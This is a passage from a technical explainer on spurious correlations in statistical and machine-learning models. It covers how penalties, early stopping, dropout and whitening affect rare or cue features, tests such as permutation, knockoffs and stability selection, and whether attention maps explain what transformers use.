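A word found in 300 reviews, 270 of them positive, gets a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, without a penalty. Its reviews have a much larger effect on the fit, so the same penalties lower the weight only to 2.12 and 1.69. The table compares the two words under these penalties and some other treatments.

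| Treatment | Word in 3 reviews, all positive | Word in 300 reviews, 270 positive |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | no finite value | 2.20 |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 0.88 | 2.12 |
| Ridge, λ = 10 | 0.14 | 1.69 |
| Lasso, λ = 1.5 | 0 | 2.14 |
| Ridge after standardising the words | 2.41 | 1.69 |
| Gradient descent stopped after 1,000 steps | 0.14 | 2.12 |
| Dropout of half the words | no finite value | 1.10 |

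With a lasso penalty of λ|w|, the rare word gets a weight of exactly zero once λ reaches 1.5, because moving the weight away from zero reduces the loss on its three reviews by at most 1.5 per unit.

How much the penalty shrinks a word's weight depends on how much evidence there is for the word, whether or not the word is relevant. If "unwatchable" occurs in three reviews, all negative, its weight shrinks just as much as that of an irrelevant word that occurs in three negative reviews by chance. A common word with a slight chance imbalance between positive and negative reviews keeps most of the resulting weight. Among 2,000 irrelevant words that each occur in 300 reviews, the most unbalanced will occur in about 180 reviews of one kind and 120 of the other. Its weight is 0.41 without a penalty and still 0.36 at λ = 10. Similarly, a ridge penalty weakened the effect of the planted patterns in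 image classifiers but did not remove it.

Standardising the features first can undo the protection. Dividing a rare word's column by its tiny standard deviation makes the entries very large in the few reviews that contain the word, so a small weight, which incurs little penalty, is enough to fit them. If λ is set so that the common word still gets a weight of 1.69, the rare word gets 2.41. As Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) point out in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization*, standardising before applying a penalty is standard practice, and some software does it by default.

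Stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as a ridge penalty. At the start of training, the gradient from the 300 reviews on their word's weight is 80 times as large as the gradient from the three reviews on theirs. After 1,000 steps with a step size of 1, the common word's weight has nearly reached its final value, while the rare word's weight is only 0.14. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares the two methods for least squares. After a training time t (the step size multiplied by the number of steps), gradient descent has learned a share 1 − e^(−ts²) of the weight along a direction with variance s². Ridge with λ/n = 1/t keeps a share s²/(s² + 1/t). Both shares are small for low-variance directions, and the expected squared error of the early-stopped weights is never more than 1.69 times that of the ridge weights.

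This implicit penalty fades as training continues, and *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) tests a method for measuring it. Early stopping and ridge also largely substitute for each other. In the linear model of *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (2024), stopping early doesn't help when the ridge penalty is at or above its best value.

Dropout does not limit the rare word's weight in this example. At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the features to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. If a word occurs only in positive reviews, a larger weight still lowers the loss whenever the word is kept, so the weight can grow without limit. Dropout halves the common word's weight, because doubling the word's feature value increases the loss on the 30 negative reviews that contain it.

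Wager and colleagues showed that dropout in linear regression is equivalent to ridge on standardised features. In logistic regression, it approximates a penalty that is small for rare features if they lead to confident predictions. They see this as an advantage for text, where rare words can be very informative. In a simulation where all the information was in 50 rare features, dropout correctly classified 73 per cent of the test examples containing such features, compared with 66 per cent for ridge. *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion about rare features without the approximation. But a rare word that matches the label only by chance also makes the training predictions confident, so its penalty is just as small.

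### False discoveries on the lasso path

Because the lasso sets many weights to exactly zero, people often assume the features it keeps are relevant. Su, Bogdan and Candès (2015), in *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path*, tested this in a setting that should have been easy. They generated 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent features, of which 200 had a true weight of 4 and 800 were irrelevant. The noise had a standard deviation of only 1. They started with a penalty strong enough to make every weight zero, then gradually lowered it and recorded the order in which features entered the model. Since the features were independent, every false discovery, meaning an irrelevant feature that entered the model, was due to a chance correlation.

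Over 100 repetitions, an average of about 32 real features entered before the first irrelevant one. Between 22 and 54 irrelevant features entered before the last of the 200 real ones. At that point, the false discovery proportion, the share of selected features that are irrelevant, averaged 15 per cent.

Least squares does better on the same data. Its chance weights have a typical size of √(1/(1,010 − 1,000 − 1)), or about 0.33, by the variance formula given earlier, far below the real weights of 4. Ranking the features by the size of their least-squares weights almost certainly puts the 200 real ones at the top. So the data contain enough information to separate the real features from the rest, and the penalty makes them harder to separate.

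The cause is the shrinkage itself. A penalty strong enough to exclude irrelevant features also makes the weights of relevant features too small or zero, and the missing part of each real effect stays in the residual, the difference between the outcome and the prediction. An irrelevant feature can correlate with this leftover by chance, just as it can with other noise. Su and colleagues call the leftover "shrinkage noise".

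A rough calculation shows how large the shrinkage noise is. At the start of the path every weight is zero, so the residual is the whole outcome. Its variance is 200 × 16 + 1 = 3,201, of which the true noise contributes only 1. A real feature has a correlation of about 4/√3,201, or 0.07, with this residual, give or take 0.03. The largest chance correlation among the 800 irrelevant features is about 0.10. Only about 28 of the 200 real features exceed that, which is close to the 32 in the simulation. As features enter, their weights remain too small, so much of the shrinkage noise persists.

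Su and colleagues proved that the lasso can't avoid this trade-off when the features are independent and normally distributed and the number with real effects grows in proportion to the total. The trade-off remains even if the outcome contains no noise, and however λ is chosen, including by cross-validation. They also showed that a penalty on the number of non-zero weights can avoid the trade-off when the real effects are strong, because this penalty doesn't shrink the weights that remain. But finding the best set of features under that penalty can take exponentially long.

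All the real effects in their simulation were the same size, which Wang, Yang and Su (2020), in *The Price of Competition*, found to be the worst case for the lasso when noise is negligible. If the effects differ greatly in size, the largest unselected one stands out from the residual and tends to enter next. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 features, their theory predicts that the first false feature is selected no later than about 72nd.

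The problem is milder when very few features are real, but it persists at realistic sample sizes. With 250 observations, 1,000 features and only 18 strong real ones, Su and colleagues found an average false discovery proportion of 13.4 per cent once all 18 had entered the model. When they removed the noise from the outcome, the average fell to 1.7 per cent. They cite earlier suggestions to use the lasso only for screening, which means shortlisting features that still need testing.

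### A cue that stands in for a shrunken feature

When correlations are systematic, shrinking a core feature's weight causes a different problem, because a feature that reliably accompanies it can take over part of its role. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* measures reliance on the accompanying feature by exchanging parts of the input. For example, a picture of a boat on blue water keeps its background, but the boat is replaced with an object from another randomly chosen picture. The measure, C, is the covariance between the model's output on such mixed inputs and the original label. Any correlation that remains must come from the background.

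The analysis uses a linear model with normally distributed features, half of them core and half spurious. The label depends only on the core features and noise, but the spurious features correlate with the core ones. Without a penalty, and with more examples than features, the expected value of C is zero. The spurious features have true weights of zero, so least squares gives them only chance weights, which average to zero.

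A ridge penalty generally makes C positive. Suppose the label equals one core feature plus noise, and a single cue has a correlation of 0.8 with that feature. The feature and the cue both have variance 1, and there are enough examples to ignore chance errors. Least squares gives the core feature a weight of 1 and the cue a weight of 0. Ridge gives them 0.81 and 0.14 with λ/n = 0.1, and 0.50 and 0.25 with λ/n = 0.6. Shrinking the core weight leaves part of the core feature's effect out of the prediction, and the cue can supply some of it. A small weight on the cue adds little penalty because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, so a weight of 0.1 adds a hundredth as much as a weight of 1.

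The lasso gives the cue no weight in this example. At λ/n = 0.1, it lowers the core weight to 0.9, which leaves a tenth of the core feature's contribution unfitted. The cue's covariance with that remainder is 0.08, below the threshold of 0.1 for entering the model. If the label is instead the sum of two independent core features that each correlate with the cue at 0.6, a tenth of each feature's contribution is left unfitted. The cue's covariance with the combined remainder is then 0.12, so the cue enters the model.

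Choosing λ by test loss, the loss on new data from the same source, tends to select a penalty that creates reliance. As λ increases from zero, test loss first falls and then rises, while C keeps rising until some larger value of λ. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that C is positive and still rising at the λ with the lowest test loss, provided that the core features are uncorrelated with one another and equally variable, and that the examples far outnumber the features. Experiments on coloured images of the digits 0 and 1, where the colour partly predicts the digit, showed the same pattern.

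Removing the penalty doesn't solve the problem for large networks. The paper also analyses a model that passes the inputs through a very large number of fixed random non-linear units and trains only the final weights. Even with λ = 0, this model makes almost the same predictions as a linear model with a positive ridge penalty, so we should expect it to rely on the cue. A trained two-layer network also still relied substantially on colours or backgrounds with almost no penalty.

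### Whitening

Ridge also favours some features simply because they vary more. Let vⱼ be a weight multiplied by its feature's standard deviation sⱼ, which measures how much the feature contributes to the output. For uncorrelated features, the ridge penalty is then

λ Σ vⱼ²/sⱼ²

If a cue's standard deviation is five times that of a core feature, the penalty for the same contribution is 25 times smaller. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that the max-margin solution is also biased toward high-variance features, since it too keeps the weight vector short. This bias matters for systematic correlations if the cues tend to lie along high-variance directions, as an image background can because it changes many pixels together.

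Whitening transforms the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two features are correlated. The penalty then no longer depends on how much a direction originally varied. Standardising only partly achieves this, because it equalises the variances of individual features but leaves their correlations. Whitening can be done without labels for the cue or knowledge of what it is.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on linear probes fitted to the final layer of trained networks, using three benchmarks with systematic cues. On Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, whitening raised worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points over untransformed data and by 23.6 points over standardised data. It also improved results significantly on CelebA, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from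 or contradicts another. The cue in MultiNLI is the presence of negation words, which Holstege and colleagues suggest may not be a high-variance feature and may be needed for the task. They acknowledge that whitening assumes high-variance features are the spurious ones, which is not always true.

Whitening can also make chance correlations much worse. In a simulation with 1,000 examples, Holstege and colleagues varied the number of irrelevant noise features and tested the classifier on data where the cue no longer predicted the label. Accuracy was poor when the number of noise features was close to 1,000. With that many features, some directions have almost no variance in the sample, and whitening enlarges them until they vary as much as the rest, so the classifier can use them to fit its training labels.

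An estimator that adjusts each measured variance before whitening largely prevented this failure, and Holstege and colleagues used it in their main experiments. On the three benchmarks, it made no significant difference compared with ordinary whitening.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

We can compare the two effects of ridge in a single case with 1,000 training examples and 900 features, each with variance 1. One is a core feature with a true weight of 1, one is a cue that correlates with it at 0.8, and the other 898 are irrelevant. The noise variance is 1. The table gives approximate average values from standard large-sample formulas. The last two columns show how much the weight errors add to the average squared error on new data, first from the same source and then from a source where the cue is unrelated to the core feature.

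| λ | Sum of squared weights due to noise | Core weight | Cue weight | Added error, same source | Added error where the cue fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 3.9 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 1.1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

As the penalty rises, the chance weights almost vanish, while the cue's average weight rises from zero to more than 0.2. The cue's weight peaks near λ = 260 and then falls along with all the others. The best penalty for the original source is about 1,100. This is past the peak, unlike in the theorem, because 900 features are too many to meet the theorem's conditions.

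The fall in C after the peak is partly misleading, because C approaches zero whenever the model's outputs do. The cue's weight rises from 12 per cent of the core weight at λ = 10 to 65 per cent at 1,000 and 77 per cent at 10,000. A classifier that uses only the sign of the output depends on this ratio, so it relies increasingly on the cue as the penalty grows.

In this example a strong penalty is worth using even where the cue fails, because it cuts the added error from 9.1 to 0.70. Chance weights are by far the larger problem when there are nearly as many features as examples. With 100,000 examples, the penalty would do more harm than the chance weights in a source where the cue fails. A penalty that gave the cue a weight of 0.14 would add about 0.06 to the error there, while the chance weights would add only about 0.009 without any penalty. Held-out data from the original source would not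 show most of the penalty's harm.

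## Statistical tests for features that match by luck

A penalty shrinks the weights that come from chance correlations, but it doesn't show which weights those are. A weight of 0.4 could belong to a core feature or to one that happened to match the outcome in this sample. To tell them apart, statisticians compare the match with what they would expect if no feature mattered. Some of these tests apply to a whole model and others to each feature, but all are designed for chance correlations.

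### Held-out data and its reuse

The simplest method is to choose features on one part of the data and test them on another. A chance correlation in one part is unlikely to recur in the other, so an ordinary significance test on the second part is valid. The same test on the first part would be invalid because the analyst chose the features for their high correlations there. But splitting the data leaves fewer examples for each step, which matters in a study of 90 people.

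The method works only if the held-out examples have no influence on the choice. Suppose a developer has 1,000 held-out examples with two equally common labels, and scores 500 classifiers that guess at random. The best gets about 55 per cent right. The developer then reverses the answers of every classifier that scored below 50 per cent and lets all 500 vote. The majority vote gets about 71 per cent of the held-out examples right, but only 50 per cent of fresh ones. Each held-out score contains a little information about the held-out labels, so a developer who keeps adjusting a model to those scores gradually fits the model to those labels.

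### Shuffling the outcomes

A permutation test needs no separate data. The analyst fits the model and records its score, then shuffles the outcomes among the examples and fits the model again. Shuffling breaks every link between the features and the outcome but leaves the correlations among the features as they were. After B shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as well as the real data) / (B + 1)

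The added 1 counts the real arrangement as one of B + 1 arrangements, all equally likely if no feature matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of methods for explaining neural networks, notes that the test is valid for any number of shuffles. Using fewer shuffles only raises the smallest possible p-value, which is 0.048 with 20 shuffles.

After each shuffle of the outcomes, the analyst has to repeat every step that used them, including the choice of features. In Alexej's version of Freedman's simulation, screening 50 irrelevant features and refitting the dozen or so that survived gave an average R² of 0.31. Shuffling the outcomes and refitting only those survivors gives an average of about 0.125, which makes 0.31 look like strong evidence. Repeating the screening after each shuffle raises the average to about 0.31, so the original result looks typical of chance.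 *Interpretable machine learning predicts Parkinson's disease severity* (2026) reran its whole procedure for each of 200 shuffles, including the tuning of the model's settings.

An analyst can also use a permutation test to assess single features. The analyst records the largest correlation any feature reaches in each shuffle, then accepts only features whose real correlations exceed, say, 95 per cent of these maxima. This method accounts for the number of candidate features and the correlations among them, without relying on the formula for the largest chance correlation.

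A permutation test's main assumption is that every shuffled arrangement would be equally likely if the features didn't matter, which is often false when the examples come in groups. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) describes a test of whether a network's activations reveal which parts of a protein line a pocket. The test shuffles labels only within each protein. Shuffling across proteins would also change how many positive labels each protein has, which would lower the significance threshold for reasons unrelated to the features.

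### A fitted correlation of 0.92 that chance can beat

Fan, Shao and Zhou compared the fit of a model with several features to the best fit expected by chance with the same number of features. Their data came from 90 people, 45 Japanese and 45 Han Chinese, in the international HapMap project. The outcome was the activity of CHRNA6, a gene often studied in research on nicotine addiction. The candidate features were 47,292 other measurements of gene activity, called probes. A lasso with its penalty chosen by cross-validation selected 25 probes. After a least-squares refit on those 25, the fitted values correlated at 0.92 with the outcome.

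The benchmark for this result is the maximum spurious correlation, which is the highest correlation that any s of the p features, with the best possible weights, can reach with an outcome that is pure noise. For s = 1, it is the largest chance correlation of a single feature. In a sample of 90 people, 25 irrelevant probes picked at random would reach a correlation of about 0.53, because each explains on average 1/89 of the variance. The best 25 of 47,292 probes typically reach 0.995.

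This benchmark has no simple formula when the features are correlated, so Fan, Shao and Zhou used a bootstrap, a simulation built on the observed data. They kept the real table of probes, replaced the outcome with random normal numbers, searched for the s probes that fitted those numbers best, and recorded the correlation. They repeated this about a thousand times to get the distribution of the maximum correlation. If the real noise is normal, the simulated outcomes are a good substitute for it at any sample size. For other kinds of noise, the proof requires far more than 90 people when the model has 25 probes.

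The table compares the fitted correlations with the benchmark.

| Probes selected | Correlation after refitting | Median for the best irrelevant probes | Level that chance exceeds 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.688 | 0.559 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.701 | 0.656 | 0.690 |
| 4 | 0.726 | 0.725 | 0.755 |
| 8 | 0.764 | 0.883 | 0.899 |
| 14 | 0.831 | 0.966 | 0.972 |
| 25 | 0.921 | 0.995 | 0.998 |

The three-probe model is the largest that beats chance at the 10 per cent level, and only narrowly. The two-probe model passes by a wider margin. There are too many sets of 25 probes for a computer to try them all, so the search adds probes one at a time and, for small sets, then searches more thoroughly among the best 40. The maximum it finds can therefore be lower than the true maximum but never higher. This makes the failure of the 25-probe model more certain and the narrow pass of the three-probe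 model less certain.

Cross-validation selected so many probes partly because of the shrinkage described earlier. Fan, Shao and Zhou explain that cross-validation compensates for the shrunken weights by choosing a weaker penalty, which adds more irrelevant features to the model.

They also caution that a model can fail this test even though some of its features matter. A separate test might correctly reject the hypothesis that every true weight is zero when the selected features still fit less well than the best fit chance could produce. They simulated data with 400 features, four of which had real effects. With 100 examples, the cross-validated lasso model failed the test in 40 to 70 per cent of samples, depending on how much the features overlapped. With 160 examples, it failed in 2.5 to 19.5 per cent. A failure means that the analyst needs more data or a better selection method.

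A pass also does not mean that every selected feature is relevant. In another simulated sample, with 160 examples and 400 features, four of them real, cross-validation selected 35 features. Stopping at the largest model that still beat the benchmark reduced this to 15, which included all four real features and 11 irrelevant ones.

### Knockoffs

*Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs* (Barber and Candès, 2014) compares every feature with a decoy, called a knockoff, to limit the share of irrelevant features among those selected. A shuffled copy of the feature would not be a good enough decoy because it loses the feature's correlations with other features. An irrelevant feature that correlates with a core feature can enter a lasso model early, while its shuffled copy tends to enter late, so entering before the copy is weak evidence that a feature is relevant.

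A knockoff keeps the correlations. If Xⱼ is the column of values for feature j, scaled to length 1, and X̃ⱼ is its knockoff, then

X̃ⱼ · X̃ₖ = Xⱼ · Xₖ for every pair of features

Xⱼ · X̃ₖ = Xⱼ · Xₖ when j and k differ

Xⱼ · X̃ⱼ = 1 − sⱼ

Each knockoff has the same relation to all the other features as its original does. The number sⱼ should be as large as possible, because a real feature can't easily score higher than a knockoff that is almost identical to it. The construction doesn't use the outcome.

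Next, the analyst runs the lasso on the features and knockoffs together, gradually lowers the penalty, and notes the penalty at which each column enters the model. The size of the score Wⱼ is the larger of the two penalties for feature j and its knockoff. The score is positive if the feature entered first and negative if the knockoff did. A core feature will usually have a large positive score. For an irrelevant feature, the original and the knockoff are interchangeable, so the score is equally likely to be positive or negative.

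This symmetry lets the analyst estimate the number of false discoveries. About as many irrelevant features score above t as score below −t, and the scores below −t are visible. For a target share q, the rule is to find the smallest t for which

(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and to select every feature that scores at least t. If 40 features score above t and three score below −t, the ratio is 4/40, so the analyst can select the 40 at a target of 10 per cent. The added 1 makes the rule slightly strict. At that target it selects at least ten features or none at all, so it can't confirm a model with only five core features.

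Barber and Candès prove that the expected false discovery proportion is then at most q, for any sample size the method allows and without knowing how noisy the outcome is. This expectation is an average over repeated samples, so the proportion in a particular sample can be higher. The proof assumes that the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise, and that there are more examples than features. A feature is irrelevant here if its true weight is zero, meaning it adds nothing once the other features are in the model.

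In 2018 Candès and colleagues extended the method to outcomes that depend on the features in any way. Their version, model-X knockoffs, requires knowing the joint distribution of the features instead. *GRIP2* (2026) explains that swapping any group of features with their knockoffs must leave this distribution unchanged, and that swapping one feature with its knockoff must flip the sign of its score. Any importance measure that meets the sign condition works, including one from a neural network. *SelectPFN* (2026) points out that the choice of measure determines the power, which is the ability to find real features, but doesn't affect the guarantee.

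### Stability selection

Knockoffs need extra columns, whereas stability selection works by repeating the selection on different parts of the data. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, draw a random half of the examples, run a method such as the lasso until it has selected q features, and repeat this about 100 times. They keep the features that appear in at least a share π of the runs. With p candidate features,

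expected number of irrelevant features kept ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

For 1,000 features, 30 selected per run and a threshold of 0.9, the bound is 900/(0.8 × 1,000), or about 1.1.

The reasoning is easiest to follow if each run on one half of the examples is paired with a run on the other half. Under the assumptions below, the lasso selects an irrelevant feature on a given half with a probability of at most 30/1,000, or 0.03. The two halves share no examples, so it selects the feature on both with a probability of at most 0.03², or 0.0009. A feature that appears in 90 per cent of all runs must appear in both halves of at least 80 per cent of the splits. The probability that an irrelevant feature does so is at most 0.0009/0.8, or about 0.0011, so the expected number of such features among 1,000 is at most about 1.1.

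Meinshausen and Bühlmann make two assumptions. The selection method must do no worse than random guessing, which they consider a harmless assumption. It must also be equally likely to select each irrelevant feature. This is true if the irrelevant features are independent and identically distributed, or normal and all equally correlated, but Meinshausen and Bühlmann concede that it isn't guaranteed in real data. For example, an irrelevant feature that is closely correlated with a core feature will be selected in far more runs than the other irrelevant features.

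In *Variable selection with error control* (2011), Shah and Samworth draw the halves in complementary pairs and show that the original bound then holds even with a single pair. *Loss-guided Stability Selection* (2022) notes that Shah and Samworth also provide bounds that need neither assumption. These bounds limit the number of selected features that the method would rarely pick on a half-sample, not the number of irrelevant ones.

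Appearing in many half-samples is weaker evidence than it seems, because the halves all come from one sample and share its chance correlations. Suppose a sample has 100 examples and 1,000 irrelevant features, and the feature that matches the outcome best by luck has a correlation of 0.34 with it. In a random half of the data, that feature's correlation is still about 0.34, give or take 0.1. It needs about 0.31 to rank among the top 30 there, so by a rough calculation it appears in about 63 per cent of the runs. This is well below a threshold of 0.9 but would pass one of 0.6, for which the bound rises to 4.5.

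Meinshausen and Bühlmann tested the method on 115 samples of the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, with the rate of vitamin B2 production as the outcome and the activity of 4,088 genes as features. They left six genes intact, chosen at random from the 200 most strongly associated with the outcome. They shuffled the other 4,082 across the samples, using the same shuffle for all to preserve their correlations. Any match between a shuffled gene and vitamin production was therefore due to chance. A lasso with a cross-validated penalty selected 14 shuffled genes. Under stability selection, the four top-ranked genes were all intact. When Meinshausen and Bühlmann also varied each gene's penalty at random from run to run, all six intact genes ranked above every shuffled one.

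### Tests on neural networks

Researchers have begun to apply these tests to the features inside neural networks, where there are often very many candidates. The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard analyses found places in its brain whose signals significantly predicted the emotional situations, because the analyses did not correct for the number of places tested.

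Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, made that correction with a permutation test. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a language model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen compared how strongly about 32,000 features responded to two kinds of text from the model Qwen3-1.7B, philosophical answers to questions like "what fascinates you?" and practical instructions such as recipes. They then randomly regrouped the texts 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference between the groups in any feature's average activation. These 200 maxima indicate how large a difference chance alone can produce among so many features.

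The regrouping treated the texts as independent, but the model had written 100 texts for each of 40 prompts. Texts from the same prompt resemble each other, so chance differences could be larger than the test allowed for. If all the texts from each prompt were identical, the typical chance maximum would be about ten times as large.

Choosing the best layer of a network also makes a lucky match more likely. *Excess Separability* (2026) proposes a test of whether a language model's training data contained the questions of a benchmark. It fits a linear probe to each layer, subtracts the score of a baseline built on nuisance features, and takes the highest result. It repeats this search over layers for each shuffle of the labels. With least-squares probes, this takes little compute because most of the calculation doesn't involve the labels and can be done once for all shuffles. With 1,000 questions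 in each of two groups, 24 layers and 1,000 shuffles, the shuffling stage takes seconds on a laptop. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression. *One Mistake, Three Layers* computes a separate threshold for each layer, because probes can fit noise more easily in some layers than in others.

A network may not have learned what a probe finds, even if the probe passes a permutation test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an experiment with BERT, an early language model, and 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Linear probes on every layer predicted whether a review was positive much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still passes on information about its input words, which a probe can use. The resulting correlation would reappear in new reviews, so it is not due to chance. Researchers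 can detect this problem by comparing the trained network with random ones, but not by shuffling the labels.

DeepPINK (2018) extends knockoffs to deep networks by feeding each feature into the network alongside its knockoff. *Provable FDR Control for Deep Feature Selection* (2025) notes that DeepPINK's guarantee requires valid knockoffs, while the original software builds them from an estimated normal distribution. The paper proposes an alternative whose guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

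Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs on features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active of the 32,768 features in one layer and used 4,096 sentences to test which ones helped predict whether a film review was positive. At a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, the method selected 129 of the 512 features.

The 10 per cent guarantee is doubtful here because the knockoffs came from a normal distribution. Normal variables are almost never zero, unlike sparse features, which are zero for many inputs, so swapping a feature with its knockoff would change the joint distribution. Enkhbayar concludes that the other three quarters of the features are noise or spurious, but a feature with a weak real effect can easily miss the threshold. Enkhbayar reads strongly negative scores as a sign of misleading features,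 but under this method irrelevant features should lose to their knockoffs half the time. Enkhbayar reports accuracy only on the training data, where it is 77.4 per cent.

These are early attempts. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of the field, still lists methods for testing thousands of neurons at once among the things statisticians could develop.

### Systematic correlations pass the tests

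A feature with a systematic spurious correlation will usually pass all of these tests, because its match with the outcome is not due to chance. The grass behind cows, for example, passes a held-out check and predicts the label in almost any random half of the photographs. Shuffling the labels destroys the match, so the feature predicts the real labels far better than the shuffled ones.

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) states this limit for models that detect Alzheimer's disease from brain-wave recordings. One probe scored 0.836 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The average score over 100 shuffles of the diagnoses was 0.503, and the p-value was 0.0099, the lowest possible with that many shuffles. The paper concludes that the probe depends on the diagnoses, but not that it is free of confounding. If a clinic had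 recorded its patients and its healthy volunteers on different machines, a probe that detected the machine would also pass the shuffle test.

Knockoffs test whether a feature adds anything to the others, so they can exclude a systematic cue when the data include an exact measurement of the core feature, which leaves the cue nothing to add. But suppose the outcome depends on one core feature, the cue has a correlation of 0.8 with it, and the core feature is measured with random error whose variance is a quarter of the feature's own. The best linear prediction then gives the measured core feature a weight of 0.59 and the cue a weight of 0.33, however many examples there are. The cue improves predictions in this source, so knockoffs would be right to select it, but the model would still fail where the cue no longer accompanies the core feature.

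## Attention maps and other displays of what a model uses

The statistical tests don't catch a systematic cue, so developers often look at which parts of an input a model uses. If a chest X-ray classifier relies on a metal token, a picture of the parts it uses should highlight the token. For language models, a popular picture of this kind is the attention map.

### How a transformer computes attention

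A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, holds a vector for each token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. At each layer it mixes information between positions. It multiplies every position's vector by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. The match between one position's query and another's key gives a score, and the scores then become shares that add up to 1:

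sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

aᵢⱼ = e^(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ e^(sᵢₘ)

Here d is the length of a key. The attention weight aᵢⱼ is the share of position i's new information that comes from position j. Position i receives the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ. If a text has two positions with scores of 2.2 and 0, their attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1.

An attention map shades each word by its attention weight. A transformer computes many sets of these weights side by side, in units called heads, so whoever draws a map has to choose which weights to show. The standard small version of BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 maps for one text. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *BERT, are you paying attention?* that researchers usually use the weights from a special token whose final vector feeds the classifier. Researchers agree less about which heads and layers to use.

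An attention weight differs from a learned feature weight in that it changes with every sentence, whereas the estate agent's weight of −20 on distance is the same for every flat. Attention weights are also never negative, so they don't indicate whether a word counts for or against an answer. Training stores the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values. A chance match can therefore change how a word affects the output through its value, without drawing unusual attention to the word.

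### High attention with little effect

Suppose the output is a single number, and call a word's effect the output it would produce if it received all the attention. A word with an attention weight of 0.9 and an effect of 0.1 contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Another with a weight of 0.1 and an effect of 5 contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. The map shades the first word nine times as strongly even though the second contributes more than five times as much. *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of explanation methods, cites a correction that accounts for the size of the value vectors.

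Even the contributions don't show which word matters more, because the word that contributes less can change the output more when it is deleted. Deleting the first word, whose contribution is tiny, raises the output from 0.59 to 5 because all the attention then goes to the second word. Deleting the second word instead shifts all the attention to the first and lowers the output from 0.59 to 0.1.

### Is attention an explanation?

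Jain and Wallace's *Attention is not Explanation* (2019) tested attention in simple recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time. It first compared attention weights with gradients, which measure how much the output responds to a small change in each word. *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023) summarises the result as showing that the two are not necessarily strongly correlated. Jain and Wallace then searched for very different attention weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, and often found them. They argued that the original weights could not be the explanation if others worked equally well.

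Such alternatives are easy to construct when words carry the same information. If two words each have an effect of 2, any split of attention between them gives an output of 2. In a recurrent network, the vector at each position also contains information from its neighbours, so a model can often get the same information from several positions.

In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had treated each attention score as if it were independent of the parameters that compute it. A trained network computes attention for every text with the same parameters, so alternative weights found separately for each text may be ones that no trained network would produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter also questioned whether attention has to agree with gradients to be valid. In another test, they used a small network that processes each word separately and takes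 its attention weights from another model. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights were less reliable than the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only one.

Jain and Wallace's search shows that an attention map need not be unique, and the reply shows that learned attention carries information about the task. These findings are compatible, but neither shows that a developer looking for a bad feature can safely ignore a word with little attention.

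Recent papers mostly treat attention as evidence that needs further checking. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter about using attention to explain a model that predicts which laws apply to a court case, but it checks the attention maps by removing the sentences with the most attention and seeing whether the prediction changes. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies why language models sometimes produce a word after an instruction not to. On prompts where the word was already very likely, its mention in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model produced the word and 0.012 when it avoided it. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both cases. The paper calls attention a "routing" signal that doesn't directly indicate what information the model uses. These experiments test whether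 attention reflects a model's computation, and none involved a planted cue of either kind.

### Gradients and deletions

Other displays are meant to measure influence directly. An attribution is a score for how much each part of an input contributed to one output. In a linear model it can be exact. If the average flat has 70 square metres, the area of an 80-square-metre flat adds 3 × 10 = 30, or 30,000 euros, to its predicted price. If the last digit of the listing number has a weight of 2 by chance, a final digit of 9 adds another 2 × (9 − 4.5) = 9, or 9,000 euros, compared with the average digit of 4.5. Both attributions describe the model correctly.

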